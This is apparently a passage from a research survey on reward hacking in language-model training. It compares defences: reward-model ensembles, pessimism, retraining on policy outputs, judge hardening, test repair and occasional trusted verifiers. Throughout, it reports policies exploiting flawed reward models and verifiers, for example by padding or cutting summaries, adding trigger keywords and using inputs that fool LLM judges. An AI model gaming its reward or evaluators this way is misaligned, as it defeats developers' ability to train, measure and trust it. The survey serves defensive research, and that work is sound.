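These experiments used artificial labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each model size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when choosing the best of 16 responses, models with different pretraining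 disagreed more than half the time.

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single reward model. Neither kind prevented exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores.

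A simple calculation shows why shared errors limit an ensemble. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Pessimism doesn't remove the shared error either. If all five models overrate a reply by 3 points, their scores agree, and even the lowest is 3 points too high. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites a study in which nine leading language model judges were worth only about two independent votes, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

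Combining scores is also difficult because training on comparisons doesn't fix a reward model's zero point. If one model scores everything 5 points lower than the others, the minimum is nearly always that model's score, and the ensemble does little more than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls each pair's total score towards zero. They still found that the minimum worked worse than the median, the mean, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

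### Cheaper and more recent versions

Training and running five reward models takes roughly five times as much compute as one, and pretraining them separately takes far more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested one shared network with three small output layers, each giving its own score. The shared network reached about the same gold score as three separate models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But its scores come from the same internal features, so they probably share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adding small trainable modules throughout the network protected better against exploitation than separate output layers alone.

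*From Curiosity to Caution* kept best-of-n improving with an uncertainty penalty that doesn't need a full ensemble. The penalty draws on random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another on familiar data, so a large imitation error indicates an unfamiliar input. The proof that this method improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified setting, which the paper says is not a realistic model of language.

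Pessimism can also work without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives a reward from each of several policies and uses the lowest. To put the rewards on the same scale, it subtracts from each one the policy's average reward on replies to the same prompt that come from outside that policy's training data.

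*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and optimises for the worst true reward that still has a chosen correlation with the proxy. The researchers had to try nine values of that correlation for each environment. Without further assumptions, the worst case is equally bad for every policy that takes any action missing from the reference data. The researchers' main measure therefore excludes such actions, although a classifier is usually least reliable on them.

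*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data led to more exploitation when the policy later trained on its own outputs. The policy found replies that fooled some members of an ensemble but not others. That later training maximised the members' mean score, so the result is little evidence about the minimum or the uncertainty score. The paper also proves that small increases in caution do more and more damage, but the proof assumes that the damage follows a particular power law.

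### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that nobody has labelled. A more direct method is to collect outputs from the current policy, have a trusted judge label them, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. These labels can repair both extremal and causal errors. VICE automates part of this process for robots by labelling everything the policy does as a failure.

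Each round of retraining delays failure less than you might expect. In the reweighting example, accepted errors overtake good outputs at an optimisation pressure of $b\approx2.65$. Removing 90 per cent of the errors through retraining moves that point to 3.80, and removing 99 per cent moves it to 4.95, so each tenfold reduction in errors adds 1.15. A retrained network can also make new mistakes on outputs it used to classify correctly, so developers need to keep the old labels in the training data.

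Whether the process ever ends depends on how many exploitable patterns the policy can reach. A simple robot task may have only a few, but a neural network that classifies free text may accept so many kinds of bad output that the policy always has another to exploit.

The number of labels needed to find an accepted error depends on when the developer collects them. When only 1 in 10,000 of the base policy's outputs is an accepted error, a random sample needs about 30,000 labels for a 95 per cent chance of containing one. After training has made accepted errors half of the outputs, five labels are enough. Retraining therefore needs few labels largely because training the policy makes the errors common, but the developer has to tolerate some exploitation first. Short rounds of training between labelling sessions limit the damage.

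Audits can supply the labels, provided the auditor doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier. Labels also become outdated. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

In the earlier probe experiments, retrained probes suppressed bad behaviour better than the originals but didn't always stop the activations from shifting. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model with new human labels.

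### Hardening judges and repairing tests

A developer can search for exploits before the policy finds them and train the judge to reject them. *AdvJudge-Zero*, as described in the survey, searched for inputs that made a language model judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the average improvement. The fine-tuned judges prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems.

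A new search still found inputs that made the hardened judges accept wrong answers between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time. The policies in these experiments apparently didn't find such inputs, but a policy trained for longer might. The result also comes from a single pairing of policy and judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports an even lower rate, 0.1 per cent, after training a judge on incomplete answers labelled as wrong, but nobody has tested that judge in reinforcement learning.

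Another drawback of searching for exploits is that an analysis of an evaluator's weaknesses could help someone attack it, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns.

Faults in program tests are often cheaper to fix. According to the survey, repairing the 18 worst sets of programming tests in one study removed about half of the wrong passes. In another, an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Closing loopholes in graders for software agents cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing real success. Most of this evidence comes from evaluating finished models, so it doesn't show whether a policy still in training would find other faults.

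If the errors are random, the developer can correct for them without changing the verifier. For a verifier with a false positive rate of FPR and Youden's index $J$, the corrected reward is

$$\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With an FPR of 0.2 and a $J$ of 0.7, a pass gets a reward of 1.14 and a failure gets −0.29. The correction amplifies chance variation when $J$ is small. If developers applied it before GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, those steps would cancel it. A related method, which needs only the rate of wrongful rejections, raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats. It failed when the reference answers were wrong ones taken from the model's own mistakes, even with the exact error rates. Neither method has a published test against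 exploitable errors.

Having a second model recheck the answers a rule rejects also addresses only wrongful rejections. One such system, TinyV, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6 per cent slower. It doesn't recheck answers the rule accepts, so it can't catch the wrong ones among them, and it may accept wrong answers that the rule had rejected.

### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

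When a perfect verifier takes a lot of resources to run, a developer can use it for only some of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic problems by alternating a perfect verifier, or *oracle*, with faulty verifiers. Where accuracy had levelled off too early, using the oracle once every 10 steps was enough to let it keep improving, though with a delay. Where accuracy had collapsed, as with the keyword "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the oracle every 2 steps.

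The difference probably arises because the faulty verifier's steps undo the progress from the oracle's steps during a collapse but not at a plateau. At a plateau, the model learns almost nothing from the faulty verifier's steps.

The oracle usually didn't remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier kept accepting nearly every wrong answer. Most of the learning then came from the oracle's steps, so the developer was effectively training with a perfect verifier at a fraction of the normal speed.

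These runs lasted 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. Using the oracle every 10 steps requires 12,800 trusted judgements, and using it every 2 steps requires 64,000. A program that does arithmetic can make these judgements with very little compute. A person who spends a minute on each answer would need about 210 hours for the first and 1,070 for the second.

Choosing which answers to check can reduce the amount of checking needed. The survey describes an experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) that trained a model using correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems and the model's own most common answers for the rest. This prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified only the most common answer to each problem. The resulting models scored about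 as well as those trained with the real answers, 35.40 compared with 35.56 in one case.

Gupta and Joshi found no method that anyone had shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The table compares the main options:

| Measure | Main assumption | Errors it was tested on | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The base policy rarely does harm, and the score omits no large benefits | Misleading rewards in three simulated tasks | Many draws per output; loses rare good outputs | Beat imitation clearly on only one task |
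| KL penalty or early stopping | The classifier is reliable near the base policy | Reward-model errors | Less improvement from training | Rare, extreme errors can need very little divergence |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Members make different mistakes | Reward-model errors, with clean and noisy labels | Several models to train and run | All members accept the same bad outputs |
| Correction for known error rates | Errors depend only on whether the answer is right | Random errors and format-based rejections | Labels to estimate the rates; noisier training | Wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes |
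| Retraining on the policy's outputs | Trusted labels cover the current policy's errors | Robot success classifiers and deception probes | New labels in every round | The policy moves to errors that nobody has labelled |
| Judge hardening | The search finds the exploits that the policy would find | Inputs that make judges accept wrong answers | A search for exploits, then fine-tuning | New searches still fool the judge 8.75–31% of the time |
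| Repaired tests | Someone can find and fix the faults | Weak program tests and exploitable graders | Work on each task | Undiscovered faults remain |
| Occasional oracle | Trusted verdicts are available during training | Planted faults in arithmetic verifiers | An oracle on 10–50% of steps | The trigger usually persists |
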